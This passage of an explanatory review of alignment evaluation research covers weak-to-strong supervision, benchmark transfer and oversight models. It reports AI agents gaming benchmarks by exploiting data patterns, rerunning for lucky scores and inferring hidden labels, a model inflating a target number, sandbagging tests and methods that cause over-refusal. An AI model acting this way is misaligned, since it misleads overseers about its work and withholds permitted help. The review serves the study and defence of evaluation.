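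This is weak evidence against the claim that errors in AI research are always hard to see. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, knew that AI had written the papers and were judging clearly poor work. Both papers deserved rejection, so we cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. A reviewer with a few hours might miss a subtle error in an impressive paper. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

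Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. When Kirgis and colleagues had it repeat one of their projects, it reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. In Epoch's test, where its task was to raise a number, it inflated that number. Two projects are too few to explain the difference, but they show that a model that reports honestly on one research task may not do so on another.

### Ranking models without an answer key

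A benchmark needs an answer key, but the tasks that most need better supervision don't have one. If experimenters choose a task they can score, a critic can say it was the wrong kind of task, but without a score the experimenters can't learn whether the method worked. A month-long research project with a known answer has the same limitation as a classification task.

Some tests are still more informative than others. Bowkis and colleagues recommend sandwiching experiments and tests on completed research too recent for a model to have seen. These can reproduce a supervisor's uncertainty, but not a mistake that every expert still makes.

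Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose to do without a trusted answer key. They count an answer as correct if no critic can convincingly show that it is wrong. The procedure works as follows:

1. One model writes a question and answers it. All the other models look for faults, and a single successful objection removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question or admits that it can't.
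3. The model that wrote the question accepts this answer or identifies a specific fault in it.
4. Judge models that have no part in the dispute decide whether the objection is right. If they disagree, people decide.

People never have to certify a whole solution. They might only check whether a counterexample refutes one step of a 50-page proof. A critic can also object that an answer leaves out something people would need in order to check it.

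The results feed into a formula much like the one for estimating question difficulty from models' answers:

chance that an answer succeeds = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − a − d))

Here s is the answering model's strength, a is the usual difficulty of the other model's questions, and d is the extra difficulty of this question. If s is 2, a is 1 and d is 0.5, the chance is 62%. Fitting the formula to many contests ranks the models separately on answering questions and on writing them.

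Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight models. The rankings correlated well with existing measures of ability and were stable when the researchers resampled the data. They also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which is encouraging for supervision across a wider gap in ability between judge and model.

The method assumes that at least one critic can find the error and will report it. If all the models share a mistake, the method counts a wrong answer as correct. A strategic critic could also stay silent about a fault it had found. The method further assumes that the judges never uphold a false objection. It drops any dispute the judges can't settle, so the rankings reflect only the disputes they could resolve. The rankings are also relative, so the best model could still be wrong about most of the hardest questions.

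Wrong answers must also contain a fault that someone can check locally. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for subjective questions and for some claims that something exists. Errors in mathematics and programs often contain such a fault, but errors in research plans and safety assessments do so less often. An assessment that treats ten related studies as independent can be wrong even if no line in any study is faulty. A critic would have to identify the assumption the studies share and persuade the judges that it might be false.

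## Whether benchmark gains carry over, and better tests

A benchmark can be useful even if it looks nothing like the real problem, as long as the methods that do well on it also do well elsewhere. In two studies from 2026, AI agents searched for training methods with high benchmark scores, and researchers then tried the best ones on other tests and larger models. The methods from the April study carried over unevenly, while those from the August study mostly held up.

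### Agents in search of a high PGR

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude models work on the weak-to-strong problem. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. All three tasks consisted of yes/no questions, and each had one test set similar to the training data and another from a different source or level of difficulty.

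| Task | Training data and similar test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Is this chat reply better than the other? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, such as training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about. Their best PGR on chat replies was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings with the others. It sent its predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search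 cost about $18,000.

The agents could invent new methods, while the researchers had only tuned old ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so test scores increasingly guided their search. Trying hundreds of methods and keeping the one with the highest PGR applies the same selection pressure to a benchmark as best-of-n sampling does to a reward model. Some of the winning method's advantage may come from luck or a quirk of the data.

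The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the datasets unrelated to the supervisor's labels, or ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others kept the luckiest of many training runs, or used the returned scores to infer hidden test labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

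The usual precautions did little to prevent this. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the different test sets, so a high score was not evidence that a method was sound. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat replies, where they found fewer shortcuts, and used mathematics and code only to test the results.

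### From chat replies to a commercial model

The researchers applied two of the methods developed on chat replies to the other tasks. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives these PGRs:

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat replies | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat replies | 0.75 | Below zero |

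The method that scored 0.97 on chat replies therefore also worked on other data. Even its 0.47 on code was about double what the researchers' own tuning had achieved. The method that did better on chat replies also did better on both new tasks, so the benchmark predicted the ranking, although two methods would keep the same order on a new task half the time by chance. The benchmark was much worse at predicting the size of the gain, which on code halved for one method and disappeared for the other.

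Wen and colleagues can explain why the second-best method failed on code. It relies heavily on the student's own answers before any training, and those were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Someone who knew how the method worked could have predicted the failure without running the test, but a PGR alone would not have been enough to predict it.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method corrects the supervisor's labels in four steps:

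1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example.
3. Combine the two opinions into a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then use its predictions to correct them again.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds in favour of A are (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, so the corrected label gives A a 73% chance. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the same calculation would give A a 42% chance, and B would remain the preferred reply.

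On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52% example. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly. They only asked the model to choose between A and B with a single token, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full reply.

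This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it. The failure also resembles the one on code, since both methods needed the strong model to favor one answer fairly clearly before training. If that is the common cause, such methods will work worst on questions where the pretrained model does not clearly favor an answer, and a developer without correct labels might not notice the errors.

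Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method the researchers tried in production. The shorter one describes it as the agents' most effective method. The technical report describes it as one of the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat replies. If the technical report is right, the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried in production. Either way, the trial covered only one method, so it is weak evidence about the others.

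If a weak-to-strong method worked across many fields, Anthropic hopes it could help train agents to judge work that nobody can score automatically, such as their own scoping of a research project. Moving to such work would be a much bigger step than moving from chat replies to code.

### Fixes for ten known failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a different goal, which was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, training models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not train these models to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so most methods trained the model on its own output.

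For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, even though its ordinary average is 53%.

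According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers then tested them in three other ways:

- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never saw it or received scores on it. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- **Conversations with an AI auditor.** An auditing tool called Petri invented new scenarios and tried to provoke the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns. The chosen method did better than no training for almost every failure and length of conversation.
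- **Larger models.** The researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement carried over.

The audits are the best of these tests for checking predictions, because the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to audit. For two of the failures, they also audited methods from different parts of the benchmark ranking. The table shows scores for how badly the models behaved in three-turn conversations, from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

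| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Following instructions hidden in data |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks were much better at separating poor methods from decent ones than at separating decent methods from the best. On deception, the method with the highest benchmark score did no better in conversation than a middling one. The lowest-scoring method slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the model significantly more deceptive in conversation than it was without training. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains level off. If PGR behaves similarly, raising it from 0.78 to 0.97 may matter far less than raising it from 0.2 to 0.78.

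Using several benchmarks was important because gains on one could fail to carry over to others. When one team of agents optimized for a single benchmark on hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means it made the model worse. A larger experiment on disguised harmful requests gave a similar result, with large gains on the chosen benchmark and an average change close to zero on the others.

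A safety benchmark can also reward a model for being unhelpful. On one benchmark of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't. Chen and colleagues could reject the methods that caused excessive refusal because they had a separate check for it in this experiment.

The check on general ability was less sensitive. For all ten failures, the best methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The check ruled out a collapse in ability, but some models may have become noticeably less useful.

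### Why one set of gains travelled further

The April agents searched for methods using one kind of task, while the August agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. The single-benchmark experiments show how much difference this can make. If the April agents had needed a high PGR on chat replies, mathematics and code together, they would probably have abandoned methods that failed on code. But the agents also found shortcuts on mathematics and code, so adding those tasks would have made it easier to score well dishonestly.

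The tests of the August methods were also easier. To count as a success on a larger model, a method only had to do better than no training. The researchers had chosen small models with plenty of room to improve, and a method could lose much of its effect and still pass. Similarly, a weak-to-strong method whose PGR fell from 0.97 to 0.2 would pass a test that only required it to beat its supervisor.

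The most important difference is that people can already measure the ten failures. If a model agrees that the Earth is flat because the user believes it, people can detect this with a benchmark and don't need a superhuman judge. The August agents could therefore get a fairly accurate score for every attempt without relying on a weak supervisor. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for this reason, and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

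The August study is good evidence that benchmark gains can predict better behaviour in conversation when people know what they are looking for. It provides little evidence that flawed labels can draw out knowledge from a model that people lack. The audits may also miss some of the same problems as the benchmarks. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the conversations, so the audits could miss any bad behaviour that this model overlooks.

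Chen and colleagues came closer to the weak-to-strong problem when they had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result doesn't show that the improvement carries over to a different test. The researchers also didn't check whether any of their improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

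### Which premise each design repairs

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from inventing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Several designs would improve on the standard experiment, but each addresses a different weakness in the argument from analogy.

| Design | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People supply the weak labels | Whether small models err as people do | How people err on work beyond every expert |
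| Several fields, each with an untouched test set | Whether a gain depends on one dataset | All five premises, though it makes the evidence on them more reliable |
| A full training step after labelling | Whether success at labelling carries over to open-ended output | Output that nobody can score |
| Oversight models trained on experiments | Strategic behaviour, and outcomes that are hard to check | Whether an experiment measures what people care about |
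| Fields where AI matches or outdoes the available judges | Whether weak labels can elicit knowledge the supervisor lacks | Questions that will never have a checkable answer |

### People as supervisors and tests that stay untouched

Human labels take a long time to produce, but researchers can reuse them. If each label takes a minute, 10,000 labels take about 167 hours. Researchers could then train any number of students on the same labels, or give the labels to a team of agents to search for better methods, as Wen and colleagues did with a small model's labels.

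Most of the methods Wen and colleagues describe could use human labels without major changes, because they need only the supervisor's answers and sometimes its confidence, not its internal activity. One method trains first on the half of the labels with the highest confidence and then on all of them. People can also state their confidence, but it may be less informative, since the participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment were overconfident.

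A fixed set of labels doesn't work for methods that change what the supervisor sees, such as debate. People have to judge new material each time such a method changes, so agents can't try hundreds of versions without a lot of human work. Researchers could use a small model as the judge during the search and have people judge only the most promising versions.

An untouched test set needs to come from a different field, or at least from data collected and labelled in a different way, because in the April study shortcuts on competition mathematics also worked on problems from another competition. Researchers also need to use the test set only once. The people or agents running the search learn something about the answers from every score, so choosing the best of five methods by their final scores makes the final test another round of the search.

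The August design handles part of this well. The operating system kept the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach, and a monitoring model had to approve each method's code before training. A later review of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as their best methods, but Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal such attempts in their reasoning, which would make cheating harder to catch.

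### Training a model on the labels

To find out whether gains in labelling carry over to open-ended output, researchers have to train models to produce such output and measure its quality. Suppose a weak supervisor labels programs as correct or incorrect, and a strong student learns to check programs from those labels. Researchers could then train a model to write programs that the student approves, and run hidden tests on those programs. If ten checkers with PGRs from 0.2 to 0.9 led to equally good programs, PGR would be a poor guide to program quality. If checkers with higher PGRs reliably led to better programs, even after long training, PGR would be much more useful.

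Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a method in which a lie detector flags suspicious replies while people or models label the data, and a model then trains on the resulting preferences. They found that the method was sensitive to differences between the data used to train the detector and the data used for preference training, and that these differences could raise the detector's false alarm rate to impractical levels.

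A test on familiar data could easily miss this. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest replies in the familiar data but 30% in the new data. Among 10,000 honest replies, false alarms would rise from 200 to 3,000.

Programs suit a full training experiment because hidden tests can score them. Plans and advice are harder to score, and the best available substitute for hidden tests may be a sandwiching experiment in which experts score the trained model's output.

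### Oversight models trained on experiments

Researchers could also train a model specifically to oversee other models. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) sets out a plan to do this at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. The oversight model would learn from a huge number of small experiments on another model, called the subject. Each experiment is a computer program, so running it provides the answer.

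For example, someone might want to know when the subject sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse when it thinks it is being evaluated. The experiment has four steps:

1. Generate a set of tasks of a certain kind, such as moderately difficult programming problems.
2. Give the subject each task twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Have another model rate the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
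4. Record whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The oversight model can learn to predict the experiment's result from the kind of task. More usefully, it can also learn to suggest kinds of task on which the subject is likely to sandbag. A person can then check the suggestion by running the experiment on those tasks.

Transluce aims for about 100,000 such programs, many based on experiments in published papers, with about 10,000 inputs each. That would produce roughly a billion examples. Later, Transluce would train the oversight model to find rare behaviour, with rewards for answers that a program can check.

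The plan also states in advance what should happen before each increase in scale. With about 10,000 examples, the model should improve on a few individual tasks. With about 100,000 examples spread over 100 tasks, training on many tasks should improve its performance on each. With a million or more, it should beat reasonable baselines on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. These milestones test predictive validity because the project could fail to meet them. Few weak-to-strong experiments have made such predictions about the next generation of models.

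This design partly repairs two of the premises, because researchers can use it to ask about strategic behaviour directly and to check the answers without an expert who already knows them. Steinhardt writes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because the results come from running the code. That is true of what the program measured, but a drop in the ratings may not mean that the subject was sandbagging. The safety label might have made its replies more cautious, and the rating model might have scored that caution as a lack of skill. A strategic subject might also recognise an artificial label and behave differently in a real evaluation.

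People would therefore still have to judge whether each program captures the question they care about. That is easier than judging a million lines of code, because the programs are short and the reader can inspect the replies. But for a question like whether a model is safe to release, deciding what to measure may be most of the difficulty.

### Fields where AI matches or outdoes the judges

In some fields, AI systems now do at least as well as the people available to judge them, and the correct answer is known or will become known. This combination was rare when Burns and colleagues wrote. These fields may therefore be suitable for testing supervision, but this is an inference from the medical and forecasting studies below, which compared the accuracy of people and AI systems and did not test supervision.

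The gap between AI and human performance is widest in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Researchers could ask general physicians to judge whether a proposed diagnosis is right, train a strong model on their judgements, and score the model against the recorded diagnosis. These human supervisors would find the task hard even with reference books, so the experiment would test human errors and hidden knowledge together. It could also show whether critiques from another model help the physicians or merely persuade them.

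A strong model may have read the published cases in pretraining. Unpublished hospital records would reduce that risk. Either way, some doctor eventually worked out the answer, so the model would know more than its supervisors but not more than the whole profession.

Mathematical proofs could provide a stronger test. Researchers could show a panel the ordinary written version of a proof that none of them can follow, and ask whether it is valid. The correct answer would come from a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. This would reproduce the situation where a supervisor has all the information but still can't understand the argument. A debate about a hidden story doesn't reproduce it, because the judge lacks information.

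Such a test needs invalid proofs as well as valid ones. Failure to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the translation may be at fault. For invalid proofs, researchers could instead use arguments for statements whose negation the checker has verified. They would also need to check that the formal statement means the same as the written one. Even then, a model trained extensively on checked proofs might represent validity very clearly, which would make its knowledge of validity easier to elicit than its knowledge of whether a plan is wise.

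An advantage of forecasting is that nobody knows the answer when the supervision takes place. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The individual results were less favourable to AI, as four of the ten professionals ranked above every AI system. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result for another benchmark, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

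In a supervision experiment, people could judge competing forecasts and the arguments for them, and a strong model could learn from those judgements. The researchers would score the model months later, once the events had happened, so the answers could not leak into the training data and the researchers could not tune their method to them. This would also reproduce the delay that makes many real decisions hard to check, though over months rather than decades.

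The main drawback is that it takes many questions to tell a better forecasting method from a worse one. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and two methods forecast 70% and 60%. By squared error, the better forecast has an expected advantage of only 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Researchers would need about 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to be twice its standard error. People and AI systems are also about equally good at forecasting, so researchers would have to recruit less skilled people to create a gap in skill.

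### Using an expensive test to check a cheap one

Researchers can't run a long experiment with human supervisors for every new idea, because the August agents alone produced 1,601 methods. They can use quick benchmarks to search for methods and a slower test to find out how far to trust the benchmarks.

Researchers might choose ten weak-to-strong methods, rank them by PGR in the standard experiment and publish the ranking. They would then test all ten with physicians as supervisors, or with a full training step, and compare the two rankings. With ten methods, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.65 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The methods should range from the best to the worst, because a comparison of only the top ten could miss a benchmark's ability to identify bad methods.

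In the deception audits, the benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones but not decent ones from the best. If PGR did the same, it would still be useful for screening. Developers would take several methods with high PGR into the expensive test instead of only the highest scorer.

Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison as models improve, since some methods depend on abilities that small models lack. In the April study, most ideas that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt failed with the small models. Wen and colleagues think they might work with more capable models. If so, a search that used only small models would have discarded ideas that work with larger ones.
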